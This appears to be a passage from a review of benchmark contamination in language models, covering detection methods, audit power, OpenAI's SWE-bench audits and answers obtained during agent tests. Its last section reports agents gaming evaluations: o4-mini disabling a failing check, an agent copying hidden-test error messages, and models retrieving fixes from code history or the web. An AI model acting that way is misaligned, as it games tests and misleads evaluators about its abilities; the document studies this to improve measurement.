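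The versions without the relevant entry scored 25 percent, as expected from guessing. In SQL, exposure raised the score by 3.2 points for Mistral and 10.7 for Gemma. In Python, it raised the score by 7.2 points for Mistral and 4.3 for Gemma. Each entry appeared 64 times in training, yet the models got at most 36 percent of the exposed tasks right. The 95 percent in the arithmetic above is therefore close to a worst case, and an auditor who knows only that a question was in the training data cannot calculate how much it inflated the score.

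Fine-tuning data can also leak a test without containing any of its questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. They looked for semantic duplicates in all of the fine-tuning data and 1 percent of the earlier training text of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. A second language model judged whether the closest matches were duplicates.

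Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, and so did 76 percent of a set of contest problems from the website Codeforces. The best of the standard filters would have removed 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones. The search also found that Olmo's fine-tuning data contained exact copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error, which was discovered only because they had published the data.

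Spiesberger and colleagues tested how such duplicates affect scores by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. Accuracy on that half rose from 66 percent to about 87 percent. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, rose just as much. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles stayed at about 28 percent. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, an improvement that extends to unseen questions from the same test but not to other tests of the same skill.

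The detective puzzles are weak evidence for the second half of that description, because the model was barely above chance on them before and may have been unable to improve. Rewritten MBPP exercises raised scores by 8.7 points on the duplicated half and 7.2 on the other half. But they also raised accuracy on a different programming benchmark from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like ordinary learning. Rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered scores by more than 8 points.

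Fine-tuning only on duplicates is an extreme case, so the researchers also tested a rate of duplication closer to what they had found in Olmo's data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions, and trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR questions that had not been duplicated than models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the version trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training. Four duplicates per 10,000 examples was a realistic rate for any single question, but MuSR as a whole made up 5 percent of the mixture, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data.

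In both Singh's experiment and this one, the planted material came in the last stage of training, so no later training could have made the models forget it. Because developers of commercial models rarely publish their fine-tuning data, outsiders have to look for the effect in the scores.

### Comparing scores on different questions

If exposure to test questions raised a model's score, the model should do worse on comparable questions it has not seen. *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination as artificially inflated performance that does not generalize, regardless of what caused the inflation. Testing for this requires no access to the training data. It also requires only the model's answers, unlike methods that probe a model for signs that it recognizes a question.

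The simplest check compares a model's scores on old questions with its scores on newly written ones. The best-known early example is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It consists of new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school arithmetic that had been widely copied by then. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues count this work among analyses that found signs of leakage and overfitting in popular mathematics benchmarks.

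Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, so some tests keep adding new ones. LiveBench regularly adds questions from recent sources, and LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems. If each question is dated, a tester can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. A drop at the cutoff suggests that the training data included some of the earlier questions or their answers. The evidence is much stronger if models with different cutoffs each show a drop at their own cutoff, because a change in the questions would affect all models at the same date.

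New questions can closely resemble old ones. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates, or questions whose text gave away the answer to another, in all of the commonly used benchmarks they examined. A programming problem published last week may need the same trick as one from ten years ago. If a model has practiced on questions similar to those in a test, as in the MuSR experiment, it will do well on both old and new questions, and comparing the two scores will show no gap. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a *control benchmark*, a different test of the same skill on which the model scores well above chance. If fine-tuning raises the target score by 20 points but leaves the control score unchanged, the model probably hasn't improved much at the skill itself.

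A comparison based on few questions is also imprecise. If a model scores 70 percent on 200 old questions and 60 percent on 200 new ones, the 95 percent margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 9 points either way, so the true gap could be 1 point or 19. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. If only a third of the old questions leaked, the gap will be about a third as large as the gain on the leaked questions.

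### Altering the questions

Writing hundreds of good questions is expensive. A tester can instead alter existing ones by rewording them, renaming the characters or replacing the numbers, and then compare each altered question with its original. Angulo and colleagues advise choosing all the changes before scoring anything and reporting the scores on both versions with their margins of error. They consider a gap between the scores evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof, only if it is larger than chance would produce.

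In the planted-exposure experiments, the method would have immediately exposed the small models that memorized MATH, because they could not solve a single reworded problem in a thousand. But it would have missed most of the effect in *LeakScale*. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain from exposure barely changed, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. It was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh renamed everything in the underlying database or data records.

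This difference arose because the MATH models had stored a long passage that began with the exact words of the problem, whereas the models in *LeakScale* had stored a short fact, a code and its value, and the code still appeared in the reworded task. A tester who suspects that a model has stored a short fact like this should change the question so that the correct answer changes too. A model that relies on the leaked answer will then get the question wrong, and may give the old answer, which is hard to explain unless the model had memorized it.

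Some alterations make a question harder. Replacing 12 × 5 with 17 × 23 in a word problem keeps its structure but requires more arithmetic, and adding an irrelevant clause tests whether a model can ignore distractions. A model that was not trained on the original questions would also lose points on both kinds of altered question.

### Public and private sets

A benchmark's makers can also publish one set of questions, keep another back, and compare a system's scores on the two. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, the ARC Prize Foundation runs systems that outside developers submit for verification on a "semi-private" set, and accepts a new score only if it is in "good agreement" with the score on the public set. The set is only semi-private because the foundation sends its tasks to AI companies' servers. The companies agree not to retain them, but the foundation concedes that some may leak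 over time.

The permitted difference between the two scores depends on the version of the test. It is 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier, and 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are closely matched in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3 it is 15 points, and the foundation expects the semi-private score to be higher because the public games are harder.

The ARC-AGI-3 range can let overfitting go undetected. For example, without tuning on the public games, a system might score 40 percent on them and 50 percent on the easier semi-private games. If its developers tuned it on the public games and raised that score to 60 percent, the two scores would differ by 10 points and still count as in good agreement. The rule would catch only gross overfitting in this case. However, it does ensure that the leaderboard shows the semi-private score of 50 percent, so the tuning would not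 raise the leaderboard score unless it also helped on the hidden games.

The foundation also tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores over the years. Models could train on the public tasks, so they should score higher on those. If that advantage shrinks, the semi-private tasks may be leaking into the training data too. This check works only when the public score is higher. For ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private score should already be higher, so a leak of the semi-private games would widen the difference.

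Close agreement between the two sets therefore has at least three possible explanations: the model had no help with either set, it was exposed to both, or it practiced on so many similar puzzles that both are familiar. Chollet and colleagues suspect that the third explanation applies to the earlier ARC-AGI tests, and the MuSR experiment shows that the effect can be large.

### Correcting for difficulty

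Every comparison so far assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard. Suppose a model scores 75 percent on an old test and 60 percent on a new one. The 15-point drop could come from contamination, harder questions, or both. People often write new questions to challenge current models, so harder questions are a likely explanation.

One solution is to run both tests on a clean *reference model* that cannot have been trained on either, for example because its knowledge cutoff is earlier than both. If the reference model scores 50 percent on the old test and 42 on the new one, the new test is 8 points harder for an uncontaminated model. The remaining 7 points of the first model's drop are a rough estimate of its inflation. The estimate is rough because an 8-point difference in difficulty for a weak model may not be 8 points for a strong one. If every question in both tests is easy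 for the strong model, the difference may disappear.

People can also serve as the reference. If volunteers who have seen neither test also score 15 points lower on the new one, the new questions are harder, and the model's drop is no reason to suspect it. The ARC Prize Foundation has published results from human players for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which allow this check where the same people, or similar groups, attempted both sets. But what is hard for people is not always hard for a model. Longer numbers, for example, slow a person down much more than they slow a program that can use a calculator.

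The ideal reference is a twin, a model identical to the suspected model except that its training data did not include the test. *Hubble* provides such twins, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used them in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* to find out which corrections work. They assembled tests of 500 questions, 30 percent of which were in the contaminated twin's training data, and tried to estimate the clean twin's score from the contaminated twin's answers.

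Averaging only the questions that the model probably hasn't memorized corrects the score if the leaked questions are a random sample. If the hard questions leaked, the remaining test is easier and the average is too high, as in the earlier example, where the true score was 54 percent and the unexposed questions gave 60. Hard questions may well leak more often, because they attract discussion and people post worked solutions to them. The opposite can also happen, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates.

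Wei and colleagues' alternative keeps every question but adjusts the credit for it. For each question they estimate the probability *p* that the model had seen it, and the probability *c* that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question counts as

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *y*.

A correct answer to a question the model almost certainly hasn't seen keeps nearly full credit. If there is an 80 percent chance that the model has seen the question, and a 40 percent chance that it would have solved it without having seen it, a correct answer counts as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.52. In the simulations, this combined estimate did best under many conditions, particularly when the model had seen the leaked questions many times.

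Both probabilities are hard to obtain. To estimate *p*, Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their training data by adding a few test questions at known rates, and then observe how the model behaves on them. Ten such questions were enough to calibrate simple detectors, but the detectors did little better than guessing on questions the model had seen only once. The method also requires the developer's cooperation before training starts, so an outsider cannot apply it to a finished model.

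They estimated *c* by using other language models to judge how hard each question was. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a predictor built on the small model RoBERTa was off by only 0.3 points across questions of all difficulties. But when the leaked questions were all easy or all hard, it was off by more than 20 points, about twice the inflation it would have had to correct in the 70.5 percent example.

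## Looking for traces of exposure in a model's behaviour

The correction that Wei and colleagues propose requires an estimate of whether a model has been exposed to each question. Auditors can search the training data for the test if they have it, or otherwise probe the finished model for signs of exposure.

### Searching the training data

An overlap check searches the training data for every run of, say, ten consecutive words in each test question. The auditor flags a question if enough of its runs appear there. Short runs such as "how many students are in the class" can match by coincidence, but a check that uses long runs misses lightly edited copies, since changing one word in every ten leaves no ten-word run intact.

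A match between a test's text and the training data is direct evidence that the text was in the data. It doesn't show that the answer was there too, since the data may contain only the original newspaper article that a reading test quotes. It also doesn't show that the model still retained the text at the end of training. But the main obstacle is that outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data.

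### Token probabilities

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. In most methods, the auditor feeds the text to the model and records the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so high values suggest exposure.

The simplest method averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in a text, but a text full of stock phrases gets a high average even from a model that has never seen it. Min-K%, a widely used refinement, averages only the log probabilities of the least probable tokens, usually the lowest 20 percent or so. The auditor flags the text if that average is above a threshold.

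Suppose a word problem has 50 tokens. The ten hardest to predict will include a character's name and the numbers, which nobody could guess from the context. A model that has never seen the problem might give each of these ten tokens a probability of about 1 percent, while a model trained on many copies might give each one 20 percent. The other 40 tokens would have much the same probabilities in both models.

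The threshold is a weak point because a large model gives higher probabilities than a small one to nearly everything, so an auditor must set it using texts the model is known to have seen or not seen. The trace is also faint, since large models usually train on most of their text only once. The method also requires *gray-box* access, meaning the auditor can read the token probabilities but not the training data. Companies that sell access to their models increasingly withhold those probabilities.

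### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs no threshold. Benchmark files usually list the questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles of the questions. If the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, the auditor can report exposure with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm, because for a model that had never seen the file, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to get the highest probability.

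This guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, a clean model might also assign that order a higher probability, since each question would help to predict the next. The test will also miss many cases of exposure. A developer may have shuffled the questions before training, or the training data may have included them one at a time in forum posts. Either way, the model could have learned every answer without learning the order. The test still requires token probabilities, and it can detect exposure only to the file as a whole, not to individual questions.

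### What an extra example does

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) presents CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a gray-box method that checks whether seeing one question from a test helps a model predict the next. An example from an unfamiliar test usually helps, because the model picks up the format and style. If the model has memorized the test, the example adds nothing new and may disrupt its recall.

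The auditor records the average log probability the model gives to a question's tokens, then measures it again with another question from the same test placed before the first. After repeating this for every question, the auditor reports the share for which the extra example lowered the model's confidence. If confidence fell on 170 of 200 questions, the score is 85 percent. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as suspicious. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 percent, but some reached 60 percent, particularly those so varied that seeing one example does little to help the model predict the next. They therefore advise comparing several models on the same test and looking for outliers. About 100 questions are enough for a stable score.

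In validation tests, CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from unseen ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90 percent every time. However, fine-tuning on some questions from the MMLU exam also produced high CoDeC scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC evidently detects familiarity with a kind of text. An auditor can use it to find exposure to material closely related to a test, but not to determine whether a developer trained on the test itself or on the practice questions published alongside it.

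### Asking for the answer

Prompted recall requires only the ability to send a model messages. The auditor supplies part of a benchmark item, such as its name or first sentence, and asks for the rest. Zawalski and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models recreated a benchmark's questions from its name alone. In other versions, the auditor hides the answer and asks the model to restore it, or asks for the answer without giving the question.

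Successful recall is weaker evidence of exposure when the model could easily have guessed the answer. One probe uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from open-source Python projects. The auditor shows a model the bug report but none of the code, and asks which file the programmers changed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites accuracy of up to 76 percent on this benchmark, against up to 53 percent on tasks from elsewhere. But the gap may exist because the benchmark's projects have clearer bug reports or more obvious file names.

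To control for this, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired 199 of the benchmark's tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects, of similar date, length and complexity. They then dropped one pair that concerned the same bug and every pair in which either bug report revealed the file's name. This left 100 pairs, so about half of the original pairs had revealed the name.

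GPT-4.1 named the right file among three guesses for 71 percent of the benchmark tasks and 61 percent of the comparison fixes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64 and 57 percent. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 95 percent interval for GPT-4.1's gap runs from −3 to +23 points. The comparison fixes came from the same public projects as the benchmark tasks, so the models may have trained on them too, which would hide some of the effect of exposure.

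Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the key lines of each fix. Their automatic scorer reported two successes for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but human reviewers rejected both. Yang and colleagues left the question open because they could not show that the scorer would detect real reproductions.

*Cross-Context Verification* proposes consistency as a different sign of recall. A model that gives the same solution in many separate sessions may be reciting it, whereas a model that reasons should give varied solutions. This test will work badly for short bug fixes that have only one natural solution.

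### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent use of prompted recall came in February 2026. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. Each task gives an agent a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the agent's change works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark.

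OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full benchmark, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The share of flawed tasks is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI chose hard tasks for the review.

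In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool recognize a certain Python notation, and its tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Another 5.1 percent had other problems.

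These flaws also make exposure more valuable, because an agent can remember an arbitrary function name that it couldn't deduce. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If exposure explained all 31, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the whole field had progressed in the preceding six months.

For the second part of the audit, OpenAI automated the questioning. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, tests and the programmers' original fix, then tried to get those details from three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer, a technique called *prefill*. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information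 had appeared. If the rating was "strong," a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed the details itself. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of the fixes or descriptions for some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of a sentence saying that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the condition that the real fix had added, which also covers a missing password, though it put the line in a different place.
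- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in the astronomy package Astropy and quoted a comment and the code below it. The fix had *deleted* those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It described the bug and gave the fix with the correct line numbers. A good programmer could work out the fix from the description, but nobody could work out the line numbers or guess the bug from its identifier.

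OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same, arguing that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model has seen. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that all three models had been exposed to material from at least some tasks. OpenAI did not publish a count of the tasks with strong evidence, and it did not ask the models the same questions about similar bug fixes outside the benchmark. *BenchChecker* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect on scores. Excluding the tasks it classed as contaminated lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8 percent in relative terms, and by more than 20 percent on tasks rated at one to four hours of work.

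### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code and code under licenses that restrict its reuse to make training exposure less likely. In the same automated questioning, models had shown fewer and milder signs of exposure to SWE-bench Pro, and none had recited a complete fix.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit of every task, puts the unsolvable share at 15 to 24 percent. Some of those tasks require the exact class names that the original programmers chose, so a model could pass them only by luck or memory.

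Answers had also leaked into the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an audit in which models did "substantially worse" once the leaked solutions and grading information were removed. Low training exposure therefore did not guarantee that a score reflected an ability to fix bugs.

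### Clues in a model's reasoning

Sometimes a model reveals exposure without any probing, as Gemini 3 Deep Think did when it used the ARC-AGI color code. The puzzles use ten colors, so a model that assigned colors to the numbers 3 and 6 at random would get both right about once in 90 tries. The chance of a coincidence is a little higher than that, because the testers noticed the clue after the fact, in one of many transcripts. Exposure, the explanation that *ARC-AGI-3* favors, is still far more plausible.

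The other case comes from OpenAI's audit. One task concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. The parameter did first appear in version 4.1 and is listed in that version's release notes.

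If neither the prompt nor the model's tools supplied a fact, a clue like this proves that the model learned it in training, but doesn't identify the source. GPT-5.2 could have learned about `edit_only` from the release notes, as any Django programmer might, without ever seeing the benchmark. That would still be privileged knowledge if the claim is that the model can fix new bugs, because release notes can't describe a fix that nobody has written yet.

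A model can show that it knows a fact without that fact having raised its score. In the Django case the fact very probably did raise the score, because the tests required the parameter and the model wrote that it would add it. But solving an ARC puzzle does not depend on knowing that 3 is green. A tester could check whether familiarity helped by swapping the numbers, so that 3 stood for another color, and running the puzzles again.

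Finding no traces of exposure is very weak evidence that a model had no prior exposure. A model can use a remembered fact without writing down where it came from, and some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning or none of it.

### How many questions an audit needs

An audit that finds nothing may have had little chance of detecting exposure. *Audit power* is the probability that a contamination test detects exposure of a given extent, if present. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate it from the share of questions exposed, the number of questions tested and the quality of the detector.

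They measure a detector's quality by its *efficacy*, the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. If unseen questions average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and seen questions average 45, the efficacy is 0.5. When only a tenth of a test has leaked, the average for the whole test rises by just half a point, to 40.5. The auditor has to distinguish that half point from chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For an 80 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, this gives

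questions needed ≈ (2.486 / (exposed fraction × efficacy))².

The average has to rise by 2.486 standard errors. With 10 percent of the test exposed and an efficacy of 0.5, the auditor needs (2.486 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 questions. If only 5 percent leaked, the number quadruples to nearly 9,900.

Many benchmarks are far smaller. With 198 questions and the same detector, an auditor can reliably detect exposure only if it exceeds about 35 percent of the test. If a tenth of the test had leaked, the audit would detect it about 17 percent of the time. These figures assume the auditor knows exactly how the detector scores unseen questions. If the auditor has to estimate that from 250 clean questions, exposure must exceed about 47 percent of the test before the audit can reliably detect it.

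Shihab and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how well any method can detect exposure. The limit depends on how much the model's behaviour differs between seen and unseen questions, counting only behaviour the auditor can observe. If exposure leaves no trace in the answers, an auditor who can read only answers cannot detect it.

The form of the exposure also affects how easily it can be detected. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small model on four copies each of 200 questions from a reading test, then measured how far the detector's scores on those questions diverged from its scores on held-out ones. The gap was about 1.0 standard deviation for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for questions with the words shuffled. Exposure to the answers alone produced no measurable gap. If these gaps are treated as efficacies, detecting 10 percent exposure would take roughly 600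 questions for exact copies and 1,260 for paraphrases.

The formula is unreliable when it prescribes a small sample. Shihab and colleagues tested it in nine settings with small open models, using the number of questions it prescribed. The audits were meant to have 80 percent power but had between 1 and 74 percent. In one set of trials, the formula prescribed only 8 to 42 questions, too few for the normal approximation it relies on. Where the researchers could estimate the number of questions actually needed, the formula's figure was typically about 59 percent of it. The formula is probably more accurate for samples in the thousands, but an auditor should treat its result as a minimum.

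Their replacement for the formula is a planner that simulates the audit. It repeatedly draws samples from known seen and unseen questions, runs the actual statistical test on each, and increases the sample size until the test succeeds often enough. In eight of the nine settings, the resulting sample sizes gave 79 to 92 percent power. In the ninth, the planner did not recommend a sample size, whereas the formula had prescribed 22 questions, which gave 1 percent power.

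Both approaches require questions the model is known to have seen and comparable questions it has not seen. An outsider auditing a commercial model generally has neither. The auditor can still say what the audit would have detected if the efficacy were 0.5, but can't establish that the efficacy was 0.5.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers usually validate detectors on large bodies of text from models whose training data is public. Shihab and colleagues cite a study that tested three leading methods, including CoDeC, on 25 models under more realistic conditions. Only 201 of 335 audits, or 60 percent, were correct.

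One reason is that seen and unseen texts often differ in other ways, such as subject or style, and a detector can succeed in an experiment by responding to those differences. Shihab and colleagues found that in six of their own early experiments, a program with access only to the texts, not the model, could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. In the study of 25 models, a method that compares a suspect set with a clean one wrongly flagged the open model OLMo 2 as having trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, possibly because those questions differed in style or difficulty from the test questions.

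CoDeC's near-perfect validation also came from an easier task, separating broad collections such as patents and program code from newer material. Benchmark audits often have to distinguish the training and test portions of the same dataset, and in the study of 25 models CoDeC gave those portions nearly equal scores.

The third method generates its own clean comparison texts, but benchmarks are too small for it to learn to imitate them well. It still gave the most correct verdicts of the three on OLMo 2, largely because its verdict was almost always "not trained on" and most of the sets were unseen.

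Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tried to detect exposure without token probabilities, so that outsiders could audit commercial models. Their method adapts CoDeC. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and asks for the next token, then asks again with excerpts from three similar documents placed before it. Most answers stay the same. Among those that change, the auditor counts how often the excerpts turned a right answer into a wrong one. The excerpts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11 in one document from a model's training data, compared with 10 and 1 in an unseen document. Testing only 16 promising positions per document limits the audit to 3,200 queries for 100 documents.

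The methods were compared on 11 open models with known training data. The ranking column gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen seen dataset above an unseen one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | Correct ranking | Seen datasets caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | Yes | 58.5% | 12% |
| Min-K% | Yes | 59.9% | 13% |
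| CoDeC | Yes | 96.1% | 70% |
| Lau and colleagues | No | 95.2% | 89% |

Zawalski and colleagues had measured 78.5 percent for Min-K% on a different selection of models and datasets, so these figures depend partly on the models and datasets tested. Lau and colleagues also used newer texts as their unseen datasets, so it is unclear how much of the separation came from differences in the texts.

The method gave no clear result on any of the five commercial models that Lau and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants when they should have continued the text, and produced the right token at only about 1 percent of positions. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text properly, but material they had very probably seen scored close to material from 2026. MMLU, which has been public for years, scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of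 the five models. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models predict familiar and unfamiliar text so well that the excerpts can change few answers. The method also depends on prefill, which some providers have withdrawn for newer models.

### What a negative result means

The value of a negative result depends on the audit's power. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a tenth of a 198-question test has leaked. If the audit has 17 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 47 percent. With 80 percent power and the same false-alarm rate, finding nothing would lower it to 17 percent.

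The statement "We found no evidence of contamination" is incomplete on its own. A more useful statement would be "We had an 80 percent chance of detecting exact copies of at least 35 percent of the questions, and detected none." Readers could then see that a leak of 20 percent remains quite possible and that the test might have missed paraphrases. They would also need to know where the 80 percent came from, because for a commercial model it usually rests on an assumed efficacy.

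In their audits, Yang and colleagues record a route for contamination as closed only when they have complete evidence against it, and as unknown when they have no evidence either way. They examined nine benchmark setups on a public leaderboard for AI agents and could not rule out training exposure in any of them, because they could not establish whether the public material predated each model's training.

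## Answers obtained during the test

A knowledge cutoff offers no protection if an agent can find the answer during the test instead of working it out. Angulo and colleagues call this *acquired contamination*. The answer may be in the test environment, on the open web, or somewhere the agent can reach only by breaking out of its sandbox.

### Finding the answer or fooling the grader

An agent can also pass without solving the task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, which evaluators call *grader gaming*. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from obtaining the answer during the test by asking whether the event changed the information the system had about the answer or how the scorer treated an answer that was already fixed.

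The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined two runs that show the difference between obtaining an answer during a test and passing the test without one. In the first, OpenAI's o3 had to repair a function and downloaded the project's latest version of it. This was acquired contamination, because o3 now knew the fix. In the second, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check. Its code passed the tests, although it had learned nothing about the proper fix.

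Cutting off the internet would have stopped only o3, and better tests would have stopped only o4-mini. Some runs need both remedies, such as one that Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, in which an agent got hold of a benchmark's hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

Evaluators often call all of this cheating, but an agent told only to fix a bug may have no reason to think that looking up the fix is forbidden, since programmers do it all the time. CAISI's *Background* disregards what the model understood to be allowed, because a score loses its meaning whenever the solution departs from what the evaluator intended to measure.

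### Fixes left in the code's history

A SWE-bench task can leak its fix through the code history, as in the leap-day example. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that when testers return a repository to the version before the fix, the later versions stay in its storage until somebody deletes them. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the environments they distribute.

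Cursor, Jain's coding-tool company, measured how often agents used such routes. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. In 63 percent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix. Across all runs, it found the fix on the web in 57 percent and searched the code history for it in 9 percent. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages, and ran the benchmark again. The score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

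The model passed about 100 fewer tasks with the channels closed. That is a large fall, but the model had retrieved about 400 of its passing solutions when the channels were open, so it could apparently have worked out most of the fixes it looked up.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the same benchmark. A leading model had copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it passed, and it still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Some of the 114 losses are probably due to chance, because a task that starts as a pass can only stay the same or get worse. A model that solves such tasks nine times in ten would fail about 35 of them on a second run even if no solutions had leaked. Dan and colleagues also cite another repaired version, on which 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were blocked,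 while 15 failures became passes. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large imbalance.

Closing the channels can also change how models compare. Cursor repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model (effort setting) | Standard environment | History removed, web restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
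| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard environment and by 6 in the restricted one. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, was level with GPT-5.4 in the standard environment but almost 4 points behind in the restricted one. The restrictions may also have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, but that is unlikely to explain most of the other models' losses, because Opus 4.6's score barely fell.

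Gui tested whether agents search for existing answers even when there are none to find. Eight models from Chinese developers, with Opus 4.8 as a baseline, worked on 20 tasks from large open-source projects, with the network blocked and the projects' later history removed. Nearly every model searched anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks. Gui attributes this habit to training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but the experiment did not examine the models' training. The count of attempts may be too high, since it includes actions such as listing the installed software, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons.

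### Answers on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged the pages that three research agents from the search company Perplexity retrieved while answering benchmark questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. This happened on about 3.4 percent of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult expert knowledge; about 1 percent in SimpleQA, a factual quiz; and 2 to 4 percent in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In one log, an agent replaced its own wrong answer with the one it had found.

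When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. Across a whole test, that drop is roughly half a percentage point.

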